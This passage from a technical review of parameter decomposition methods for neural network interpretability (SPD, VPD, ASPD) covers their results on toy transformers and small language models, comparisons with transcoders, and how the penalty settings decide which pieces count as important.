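| Matrix | First $s$ | $m$ | Final $s$ | Random position | Used in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
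| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

This is almost exactly the expected circuit. The only clear exception is the first layer's key subcomponent, which is sometimes important at positions that should not matter.

Christensen and Riggs Smith also found that this key subcomponent matches a token at one position with the position after it, so that $m$ can find its predecessor. When they left the position information out of $m$'s query, $m$'s attention to the first $s$ fell from 1.0 to 0.09. For comparison, they simplified the same model by repeatedly removing its smallest singular values, but this method needed more pieces than SPD did to match the output.

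With the masks set to the importances, the final prediction hardly changed (a KL-divergence of about 0.0001). The second layer's attention pattern also hardly changed (0.002), but the first layer's changed much more (0.385). The first layer's pattern probably changed because training scores only the last token. Most positions in the first layer have no effect on that token, so the decomposition can drop their queries, and attention without a query is spread evenly over the available tokens. The decomposition therefore describes only the part of the model that solves the task.

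We know from the circuit which positions should matter, but not how each matrix should be split. For five of the six matrices this doesn't matter because one subcomponent is enough. The second layer's value matrix has to carry the identity of $m$, one of 128 possible tokens, and a single rank-one subcomponent can only write one direction with varying strength, so it makes sense that SPD needs several there. But we have no independent answer against which to check that there should be 11, with about five important at a time. Christensen and Riggs Smith themselves note that the ground truth is hard to establish even for a toy transformer.

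## How well does it carry over to language models?

Nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model in advance, so researchers have to judge the pieces indirectly. For example, they can check whether the important pieces alone reproduce the model's output, and whether changing one piece has the expected effect.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

In November 2025, Christensen and Riggs Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 small correctly predicts the last word of both. Each matrix started with 768 subcomponents, but only 96 in the whole model were still active after training.

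This number makes the model look slightly simpler than it is because, as in the induction-head network, a layer with no active query or key subcomponents still passes information along through evenly spread attention. Christensen and Riggs Smith therefore don't compare their result with methods that prune a network.

Three subcomponents in the first MLP layer stood out. Two were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Riggs Smith removed their directions from the original model's weights:

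$$W\leftarrow W-(\hat u^\top W\hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^\top$$

Here $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ are a subcomponent's write and read vectors, scaled to length 1. The edit made the model much less likely to predict the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, suppressing both pieces caused the largest drop. A further test on 100 facts written by GPT-5 checked that the edit wasn't specific to one example. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods", so the edit removed only the step from athlete to sport.

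Because the test edits the target model's own weights, its results can't come from computation that SPD introduced. But the formula removes everything that $W$ sends from $\hat v$ to $\hat u$, which can be more than the subcomponent. In the three-piece split from earlier, the third piece is a matrix of ones, while the formula would subtract a matrix of twos, because the other two pieces also send some signal from $\hat v$ to $\hat u$. A large effect therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that the subcomponent has the right size or importance.

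Two sentences are also too few to determine what the pieces represent. A piece that only identified Bryant would pass the same test, since the model has to identify him to name his sport. Christensen and Riggs Smith suggest that some facts originate as early as the first MLP layer. They show that the layer where an edit works best need not store the fact, because the model can still predict the sport with that whole layer set to zero. This check doesn't work for the first layer, since removing it breaks the model.

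Bushnaq and colleagues object that no one applying SPD to a language model had measured reconstruction under worst-case masks. They consider this measurement necessary for showing that a decomposition is mechanistically faithful. The GPT-2 work also lacked a penalty like VPD's frequency-minimality loss, which discourages one subcomponent from performing several functions.

### A whole model in 9,972 pieces

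For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own four-layer model on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. The table counts a piece as in use if its mean importance is above one in a million, the same threshold as earlier, and as important at a position if its importance there is above 0.

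| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | In use after training | Important per token position | Share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The average of 205 works out to about 8.5 per matrix, and each matrix can have rank up to 768. Even if all 205 came from the largest matrices, they would contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers, compared with the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices.

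Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. In the second layer's value matrix, one responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another mostly to words about time and place, such as "December" and "South". The query and key pieces in this layer generally have nonzero weights in all six attention heads, and none is confined to a single head. This supports the idea that heads are not the natural units of attention, although a nonzero weight doesn't prove that a piece does anything useful in that head.

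The second layer's query matrix has only 15 subcomponents in use. Their sum has rank at most 15, while the original matrix is 768 by 768. The rest of the original must be in subcomponents with almost no importance or in the delta-component. According to the decomposition, the model hardly needs this remainder. We can test this by removing the unimportant pieces and measuring how well the model still predicts text.

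### How much do the important pieces reproduce?

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the validation loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token. All rows except the first leave out the delta-components.

| Masks | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
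| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pretraining compute recovered is the fraction of its original training that the target model needed to reach the same loss as the important pieces alone. Pretraining took 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means that these pieces predict text about as well as the target model did after 11,800 steps. The loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

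Bushnaq and colleagues know of a published figure for only one other method. Replacing the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a form of sparse dictionary learning, recovered 10%. VPD's figures are similar, even though it decomposes the whole model. However, GPT-4 is a very different model, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes similarly efficient pretraining.

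If the unimportant pieces made no difference, every row would have a loss of about 2.71. Removing all of them raises the loss by 0.23, to 2.94, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth. Random masks leave these pieces at about half strength on average and raise the loss by 0.13. The unimportant pieces together therefore still help the model, even if each contributes very little. Worst-case masks cause much larger errors.

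Using the importances themselves as masks gives a higher loss than rounding every nonzero importance up to 1, because it runs pieces with intermediate importances at reduced strength. Also dropping pieces with nonzero importances of 0.1 or less adds only 0.01 to the loss.

### Transcoders

Transcoders are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, while a unit in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with each kind of transcoder and compared the increase in loss with VPD's. VPD increased the loss less at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP layer or active parameters.

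This comparison favours VPD because VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. When several layers are replaced at once, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders trained on each kind of input.

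| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders are trained and tested under the same conditions, but the transcoders do far worse when the conditions differ. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating the layers faithfully.

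VPD's stability is less surprising because its training masks random selections of matrices, which creates conditions similar to both tests. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the two kinds of input would be a fairer comparison. The transcoders were also trained on only 500 million tokens, compared with about 13 billion for VPD.

VPD has a clear advantage over transcoders in that the number of subcomponents it uses doesn't simply reflect how many it starts with. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents, each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Larger transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their extra units.

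Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure how coherent the pieces are. In this test, a language model has to identify the one text that doesn't activate a piece among several that do. When importances of 0.1 or less counted as inactive, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activations, and better than those trained on the final output. Without this cut-off, it scored much worse. The cut-off is reasonable because the ignored importances hardly affect the loss, but the need for it means that a nonzero importance alone is a poor guide to what a piece does.

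### Different seeds give different pieces

The pentagon model split into the same pieces with every random seed, but the language model did not. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds, matched each vector in one run to the most similar vector in another, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Objects compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
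| VPD subcomponents (whole rank-one matrices) | 0.28 |
| VPD components (groups of subcomponents) | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on each layer | 0.61 |

Before training, the similarities were about 0.13 for VPD's read and write vectors and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so training does produce some similarity between the runs. Whole subcomponents score lower than either vector alone because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors.

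Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. A network might have many equally faithful decompositions, and runs with different seeds could produce different ones. In that case, a claim that 205 particular pieces are important would be relative to one run. The table also doesn't show whether different runs assign importance to the same computations in different ways or identify different computations as necessary.

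The low similarity also weakens one of the tests for feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for pieces in a small decomposition that match more than one piece in a large decomposition, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found multiple matches for 57% of per-layer transcoder units but only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. If the average best match between VPD runs is only about 0.48, many subcomponents probably have no match, so few could have two. The stable number of pieces is better evidence against splitting.

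### Grouping pieces that are important together

In the toy networks, researchers could group subcomponents into components because they knew the features. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions. They look for groups that minimise the description length

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which any member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The first term is the cost of naming each group that a position needs. The second is the cost of describing the group's contents, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

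Merging two subcomponents removes one name from the description when both are important, but adds an unnecessary subcomponent when only one is. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and the two subcomponents are important equally often. With $\alpha=1$, merging them shortens the description if the second is important at more than about 13% of the positions where the first is. With $\alpha=10$, the threshold is about 60%. The groups therefore depend heavily on $\alpha$. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses because single subcomponents were usually interpretable.

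The method also compares importances only at the same position. In an induction head, the query piece works at one token and the key piece at an earlier one, so the two might never be important at the same position even though they belong to one mechanism.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment on Goodfire's website that was not peer reviewed, Mayner tested whether shared importance is a good basis for grouping subcomponents. He expected Fisher cosine, which uses gradients to compare the subcomponents' effects on the output, to work better. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, shared importance scored 0.99 and Fisher cosine scored −0.01, where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance.

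This is strong evidence that the importances contain the grouping information in these networks, although computing the score requires knowing the number of groups in advance. Converting importances to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.1 gave nearly the same score, 0.98. A threshold of 0.01, the default in VPD's grouping method, gave 0.76, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no real difference. On another set of artificial decompositions, where shared importance carried no information about the groups, shared importance scored about 0 and Fisher cosine scored 0.36.

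Mayner also compared ways of grouping the 67-million-parameter model's subcomponents. With 1,024 groups, grouping by shared importance allowed more compression than two gradient-based alternatives for the same damage to the predictions. He then tested groups selected for particular behaviours, such as predicting "her" after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to". For that prompt, removing the selected groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 when the grouping used shared importance, and by less than 2 with either alternative. Switching on only the selected shared-importance groups closed 99.9% of the gap between the model with all groups off and with all groups on, while the alternatives closed almost none of it.

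The large drops call for some caution. A drop of 14.2 makes "her" far less likely than a uniform guess among 50,277 tokens, which would give a log-probability of −10.8. The shared-importance groups also disrupted unrelated text much more. In the closing-bracket tests, their average KL-divergence on such text was 6.2 higher than that of one alternative. Some of the apparent necessity probably comes from general damage to the model, so the recovery results are better evidence for the grouping.

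### Editing single pieces

If a subcomponent has a specific role, changing it should alter one behaviour without affecting others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent in the third layer that is important on the first characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with one that pushes the model towards the token "o", so that the model would predict surprised faces. They kept the read vector the same, so the edit should affect a colon in an emoticon but not in ordinary text.

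The edit worked, but LoRA did better with enough data. LoRA is a standard fine-tuning method that adds a trainable low-rank matrix to the existing weights. Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRAs on the same weight matrix to predict "o" while changing other predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, but not on text in general. With 947 examples, it caused fewer side effects on both.

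Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. They also used the subcomponent's importance to choose LoRA's training examples and the tokens on which they measured success. LoRA therefore benefited from the decomposition, and the test can't detect emoticons that the importance function missed.

A later experiment on the same decomposition had better results with very little data. It aimed to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. A researcher at Goodfire first trained multipliers for 16 relevant subcomponents, then noticed from their labels that most concerned foreign languages in general. Only one label mentioned German alone, so he trained just that subcomponent's multiplier. Four German tokens were enough to make German predictions no better than uniform guessing, with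 an increase in English loss of less than 0.1, whereas LoRA needed 32 tokens.

The single multiplier also left French and Spanish almost intact, although the training objective protected only English. It damaged Italian, so the label "German" was incomplete. The comparison favors the method because the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text. With more German training tokens, LoRA overtook the version with 16 multipliers. The best single multiplier was negative, which reverses the piece instead of removing it. Masks never go below 0, so the experiment is evidence that the piece has a specific role, but doesn't directly test its importance values.

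### An independent test on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They compared it with their own method, ASPD, which learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together. Each piece switches on when its matching feature is present.

On Gemma-2-2B, VPD's intruder-detection score was 0.20, the same as guessing, compared with 0.62 for ASPD. VPD's pieces also tended to be active on the same tokens. For an average pair, 44% of the tokens that activated either piece activated both, compared with 3% for ASPD. VPD also did clearly worse than ASPD on Qwen-3-8B.

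Cao and colleagues attribute much of the problem to VPD's reliance on the final output, because the training signal must pass back through every later layer. Adding a loss on the output of the decomposed matrix itself made VPD's pieces more interpretable and more distinct, though still less so than ASPD's. Their explanation is a plausible reason to doubt that VPD's results on a four-layer model will carry over to deep ones.

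The chance-level score is less damaging than it looks. Cao and colleagues count a piece as active whenever its importance is above 0, a threshold that also gave poor scores in VPD's own language model. They also forced an average of 32 pieces to be active in a single matrix, nearly four times the average per matrix in that model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD needs extensive tuning for each new model, and researchers who propose a rival method have less reason to tune it.

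ASPD's better scores also don't show that it identifies the pieces a model needs. It trains with each piece either fully on or fully off according to its feature, and never tests what happens when inactive pieces are partly restored. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's ablation losses and its requirement that the pieces sum to the original weights, but left both out because the effects were mixed or negative. A method that lacks them can learn coherent pieces that reproduce a matrix's output but compute it differently from the original weights.

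## Why is the line between important and unimportant hard to draw?

ASPD switches each piece fully on or off, whereas SPD and VPD treat importance as a matter of degree. But to list the pieces a network uses on an input, we have to choose a cutoff. This is hard because many pieces have small but nonzero effects, and some matter only when others are missing.

### How large does an effect have to be?

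Consider again the simplified case where contributions add up, this time with a single subcomponent that contributes $z$ to the output. Its expected squared error under random masks is $\tfrac13z^2(1-g)^2$, and training weighs this against the penalty on importance. The importance therefore settles at the value of $g$ that minimises

$$\tfrac13z^2(1-g)^2+\beta g^p$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty ($\beta_3$ in SPD's loss) and $p$ is its exponent. This is only an illustration, because real subcomponents interact, but it shows how the two settings determine the cut-off.

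With $p=1$, the minimum is at

$$g=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{3\beta}{2z^2}\Big)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a contribution of 1 gets an importance of 0.85, and any contribution below 0.387 gets 0. With $p=2$, the minimum is at $g=z^2/(z^2+3\beta)$, which is 0 only when the contribution is 0. As $p$ approaches 0, the penalty becomes a constant $\beta$ for any importance above 0. A partial importance is then penalized as much as a full one, so $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $|z|=\sqrt{3\beta}$, or about 0.548.

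The table gives the importances for $\beta=0.1$.

| Contribution | $p=2$ | $p=1$ | $p=0.4$ | $p$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |

In practice, $\beta$ sets how much error to tolerate, which the definition of importance doesn't specify. If a piece contributes 1 to the output and has an importance of 0.85, removing the other 15% changes the output by 0.15, so that 15% isn't useless. It is removed because the lower penalty makes up for the error.

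According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adding a loss computed with masks set exactly to the importances also tightens the estimate of how far a subcomponent can be scaled down. In the illustration, this extra loss is $z^2(1-g)^2$, three times the expected loss under random masks. Adding the two with equal weight at $p=1$ raises the importance of a contribution of 1 from 0.85 to 0.96 and lowers the cut-off from 0.387 to 0.194. Dividing $\beta$ by four would have the same effect.

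### Lowering the exponent during training

In p-annealing, VPD steadily lowers the exponent $p$ from 2 to 0.4, passing 1 at step 250,000 of 400,000. In the illustration, this gradually separates contributions that start out with similar importances. The importance of a contribution of 0.4 falls from 0.35 to 0, while that of a contribution of 0.6 rises from 0.55 to 0.81.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that the number of important subcomponents per position usually starts high and falls steadily as $p$ decreases. They find that early in a run, the penalty predicts the final number better than the current count does.

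The illustration suggests one reason why starting with a large $p$ makes optimisation easier. When $p$ is below 1, the slope of $g^p$ grows without limit as $g$ approaches 0, so an importance that starts close enough to 0 falls to 0 even if a high value would be better. At $p=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best importance for a contribution of 0.6 is 0.81, but gradient descent can't reach it from a starting value below about 0.055. At $p=2$ the penalty is almost flat near 0, so importances don't get stuck there.

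Even with annealing, the result still depends partly on the starting point. For a contribution of 0.5, an importance of 0 gives the lowest total at the end of the run, but if $p$ falls slowly enough, the importance stays in a second, slightly worse minimum at about 0.70. Two subcomponents with equal effects could therefore be classified differently.

SPD used a fixed $p=2$ for the compressed-computation networks, which may be why the three-layer network had so many importances slightly above 0. With $p=2$, the pressure to shrink an importance weakens as it gets smaller, so there is little to push it all the way to 0.

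### The line is different for common and rare pieces

VPD's frequency-minimality loss moves the cut-off again, by a different amount for each subcomponent. Suppose all importances are 0 or 1, so the exponent makes no difference. Making a subcomponent important at one more position then adds 0.0003 to the penalty there if it is important nowhere else in the batch, but about 0.0015 if it is already important at 10% of the batch's positions.

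A common subcomponent therefore has to prevent about five times as much reconstruction loss at a position as a rare one to count as important there. Since the squared error grows with the square of the contribution, its contribution has to be about 2.2 times as large. Even on the same token, their importances are measured against different standards.

In the end-of-training losses that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the two penalties total about 0.22 per position. Around 205 subcomponents are important at each position, so the penalty is roughly 0.001 for each. Very roughly, then, a subcomponent counts as important in this decomposition if leaving it out would raise the reconstruction loss by about 0.001.

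### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Bushnaq and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ on the compressed-computation model, switching on one feature at a time. They found one important subcomponent of the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ per feature, as described earlier, only with a suitable value of $\beta$.

When $\beta$ was too small, a single feature made many subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ important. When it was too large, the importances of the right subcomponents fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses were high. The output matrix also split into too many pieces, many of which had small importances for features other than their own.

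The illustration explains why the importances fall, since $z^2/(z^2+3\beta)$ gets smaller as $\beta$ grows, but it doesn't explain the splitting, which came largely from SPD's negative masks. The importances probably still shrink without negative masks, because the formula gives the same shrinkage in that case, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't say whether this happens.

In an ideal setting, Bushnaq and colleagues claim, any $\beta$ above 0 would be enough to make the desired decomposition the best solution, however small it was. They give three conditions for this:

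- The loss has no noise from using a limited batch of inputs.
- Numbers have unlimited precision.
- Inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output at all.

The formulas make the claim plausible. If every unneeded piece contributes exactly 0, even a tiny penalty brings its importance to 0. The importances of the needed pieces approach 1 as $\beta$ shrinks, so there is then no reason to use a larger $\beta$.

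Real training violates all three conditions. A tiny penalty can get lost in rounding errors or in the random differences between batches. Larger batches and more precise arithmetic would help, but the third condition depends on the network. In superposition, a mechanism for an absent feature can still add a little interference to the output.

Suppose interference contributes at most 0.05 and every mechanism in use contributes at least 0.5. With $p=1$, any $\beta$ between about 0.0017 and 0.17 separates the two, so the largest suitable value is 100 times the smallest. If the weakest mechanism in use contributes only 0.1, the largest suitable value is four times the smallest. If some mechanisms in use contribute less than the interference, no value of $\beta$ separates the two.

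A feature in a toy network is usually clearly on or off, but a language model probably has effects of every size, with no wide gap where we could draw the line. This may be why many values of $\beta$ worked in toy networks, while $\beta$ became one of the most sensitive settings in VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that inactive circuits in superposition are "somewhat" involved in computing the output. They usually consider it worthwhile to leave these circuits out, because the resulting description is much shorter and still predicts the model's behaviour in almost all the cases they care about. This is reasonable, but it makes the list of important pieces depend partly on how much accuracy we are willing to give up. It also assumes that many small effects don't add up to a large one.

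In an appendix to the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several ways to check the choice of $\beta$:

- Estimate how much error interference could cause, and make sure that the reconstruction losses are no larger than that.
- Look for mechanisms that are already known. In a language model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations, each token in the vocabulary should have its own mechanism.
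- If no mechanisms are known, insert one. For example, one could add an identity matrix to a layer and check that SPD recovers it as a single component of high rank.
- Check that at least some importances equal 1 on most inputs. If they don't, $\beta$ is probably too high.

The last check is the easiest but the weakest, because it can only show that $\beta$ is too high. The embedding test wasn't available for VPD's language model because the decomposition left out the embedding matrix. Inserting an identity matrix seems the most useful test for a large model, because the correct answer is known and the model's real interference is still present. But the identity matrix is needed on almost every input, so recovering it wouldn't show that $\beta$ is right for rarely used mechanisms.

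### Cut-offs after training

Even with a good $\beta$, someone has to decide which of the remaining small importances to count. Bushnaq and colleagues use a threshold of 0 to count important subcomponents, 0.01 to group them and 0.1 to select the examples from which a language model writes their labels.

They find it much easier to tell whether a subcomponent is used at all. When they average each subcomponent's importance over a batch and plot the averages on a logarithmic scale, a sharp gap typically separates the used subcomponents from the unused ones. Counting the inputs on which a subcomponent has any importance works less well, because there are often tiny, meaningless values.

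Raising the threshold doesn't make every decomposition interpretable. Ignoring small importances had helped with VPD's own language model, so Cao and colleagues repeated their interpretability test of VPD with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1. The scores on the two larger models stayed near chance. Tiny importances therefore can't be the main reason VPD scored poorly on those models, although insufficient tuning still could be.

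ASPD avoids thresholds on importance by fixing the average number of active pieces per token. This has the same problem as APD's $k$, because nobody knows the right number in advance. The chosen number then determines where the line falls, regardless of how large the effects are on either side.

### When two pieces can replace each other

So far, each piece has had an effect of a definite size. With redundancy, the size depends on which other pieces are present. Take the earlier pair of pieces that each add 1 to a total capped at 1. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the output is

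$$\min(1,\,m_1+m_2)$$

As before, the importances only have to add up to at least 1, so $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ all have zero reconstruction loss, and only the penalty can distinguish them. The penalty is $\beta$ for the uneven solutions, whatever the exponent $p$, and $2^{1-p}\beta$ for the even one. At $p=2$ the even solution's penalty is half that of the uneven ones. At $p=1$ all three penalties are equal, and at $p=0.4$ the even solution's is about 1.5 times as large.

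P-annealing therefore changes the preferred answer during the run. Training should at first give both pieces an importance of ½, then favour one and drop the other after $p$ falls below 1. Nothing about the network determines which piece is favoured, so a slight difference left over from the random starting values could decide it.

Substitution between pieces might explain some of the disagreement between VPD runs with different random seeds. Two runs can reproduce the output equally well even if a piece is important in one and its substitute is important in the other. But the comparisons between seeds measured the directions of the pieces, which could differ for other reasons, so we can't infer from them how common such substitutions are.

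Redundant pieces are also easier to lose altogether. Suppose both have an importance of 0, so their masks vary independently between 0 and 1. The masks add up to less than 1 only half the time, and usually not by much, so the expected squared error is just $\tfrac1{12}$. It would be $\tfrac13$ for a single piece that contributes 1 and has no substitute.

With $p$ near 0 and $\beta=0.1$, keeping one of the redundant pieces adds 0.1 to the loss, while dropping both adds about 0.083. Training would therefore give both an importance of 0, even though removing them together lowers the output from 1 to 0. It would give a piece with no substitute an importance of 1. So a penalty weak enough to keep separate pieces can be too strong to keep any of the redundant ones.

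More broadly, a matrix can be split in many ways, as we saw with the two-by-two matrix. Cao and colleagues narrow the choice partly by training ASPD's pieces to reproduce the matrix's output.

This can remove the ambiguity for the capped pair. If both pieces belong to one matrix and the cap comes later, the matrix's output is 2, and reproducing it takes both pieces, so both count as active. However, this measures what the matrix computes on this input, including work that the rest of the network then ignores, whereas SPD looks for a set of pieces that is enough to produce the final output.

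### Importance and counterfactual dependence

One common definition of a cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. The outcome is then said to depend counterfactually on that event. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish importance from counterfactual dependence, citing David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) and Aaron Mueller's *Missed causes and ambiguous effects* (2024).

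For example, if we tested the capped pair by removing one piece at a time, we would conclude that the network needs neither piece.

The VPD paper says that if a subcomponent has an importance of 1, we shouldn't be able to ablate it without affecting the output. For the solution $(1,0)$, this is true only if the second piece might be missing too. An importance of 1 therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing only that piece, which someone editing a model might want to know.

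A real network can survive the loss of an important piece through self-repair, for which Bushnaq and colleagues cite *The hydra effect* (2023) by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues. We can model this with a main piece and a backup that supplies whatever the main piece leaves out:

$$\text{output}=m_1+m_2(1-m_1)$$

When the main piece and the backup are both at full strength, the main piece supplies the entire output of 1. If we remove the main piece, the backup supplies the 1 instead.

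The importances $(1,0)$ pass, and so do $(0,1)$, because the formula equals $1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$, which stays the same if we swap the two masks. The even solution $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ fails, since the output can drop to 0.75. The table compares this pair with the capped pair and the earlier pair of canceling contributions, +1 and −1.

| Pair | Effect of removing one piece | Effect of removing both | Importances that pass |
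|---|---|---|---|
| Capped total | None | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Any that add up to at least 1 |
| Main piece and backup | None | Output falls from 1 to 0 | At least one equal to 1 |
| Cancelling contributions | Output changes by 1 | None | Both close to 1 |

The solution $(0,1)$ is a problem for interpreting the network because it marks the backup as important and the main piece as unimportant, although the backup did nothing when the target model processed this input. The pieces marked as important do reproduce the output, but we can't learn from them how the target model produced it.

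The importance function's design affects how likely this mistake is. Suppose the backup's reading is 0 whenever the main piece is intact. SPD's small networks take only a subcomponent's own reading as input, so they can't distinguish inputs that need this output from inputs that don't. They would have to mark the backup as important on all of them, which would incur a large penalty. VPD's function uses activations from the whole model, so it can mark the backup as important only where the output is needed. This makes it more accurate in other cases but gives it less protection against this mistake.

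The frequency-minimality loss can favour either the main pieces or their backups. If ten main pieces, each needed on a different 1% of positions, all share one backup, listing the main pieces gives a frequency penalty about 28% lower than listing the backup on all of those positions. But if one common main piece has ten specialised backups, listing the backups gives the lower penalty.

We can look for such cases by comparing importance with subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly a piece responds in the unmasked model. A piece with an importance of 1 and an activation near 0 may be a backup. This comparison would miss a backup that always responds strongly but has its effect suppressed later.

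### Predicting a cut-off for each piece

Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's importances are largely binary, although subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees. The more we value a short description over an accurate one, the more subcomponents we will want to drop, starting with those that have the least effect. They propose replacing importances with graded cut-offs. To do this, they suggest training a function to predict the point along this trade-off at which each subcomponent should be dropped, rather than fixing the trade-off before training.

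In the earlier illustration with $p$ near 0, a piece that contributes $z$ drops out when $\beta$ exceeds $z^2/3$. Pieces that contribute 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would have cut-offs of about 0.33, 0.12, 0.053 and 0.013. A user could choose $\beta=0.2$ to see only the largest piece, then lower $\beta$ to 0.05 to see three of the four, without training a new decomposition.

Fractional importances already provide some of this information, and we can round them at different thresholds. But Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD doesn't really train them for this purpose, and the illustration suggests why they are a poor substitute for a predicted cut-off. With a small exponent, contributions of 0.2 and 0.4 both have an importance of 0, so no threshold can separate them, while a predicted cut-off would.

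Graded cut-offs would handle differences in size better than they would handle redundancy. For the capped pair, the first piece would drop out at $\beta=\tfrac1{12}$ and the second would never be needed, but the function would still have to choose arbitrarily which piece comes first.

A single cut-off also assumes that a more detailed description keeps every piece of the simpler one, which isn't always true. Suppose piece C alone gives an output of 0.9, A and B together give exactly 1, and the network uses the larger result. If $\beta$ is somewhat above 0.01, the best description is C alone, with an error of at most 0.1. Below about 0.01, the best description is A and B, and C becomes unnecessary. So C is important in the rough description but not in the accurate one, which a single cut-off can't express. One could give $\beta$ to the importance function as an extra input and vary it during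 training, so that the function learns a separate set of importances for each level of detail.

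## What do random masks miss that worst-case masks catch?

Whatever importance threshold we choose, we should be able to remove any combination of the parts below it without changing the output much. Random masks test this only on average, so the average error can be small even when some combinations ruin the output.

Suppose 1,000 pieces have an importance of 0, and half of them add 0.01 to the output while the other half subtract 0.01, so they cancel at full strength. If contributions simply add up, the expected squared error under random masks is $1000\times0.01^2/12$, or about 0.008. The worst mask keeps the 500 positive pieces and removes the 500 negative ones, which changes the output by 5, for a squared error of 25.

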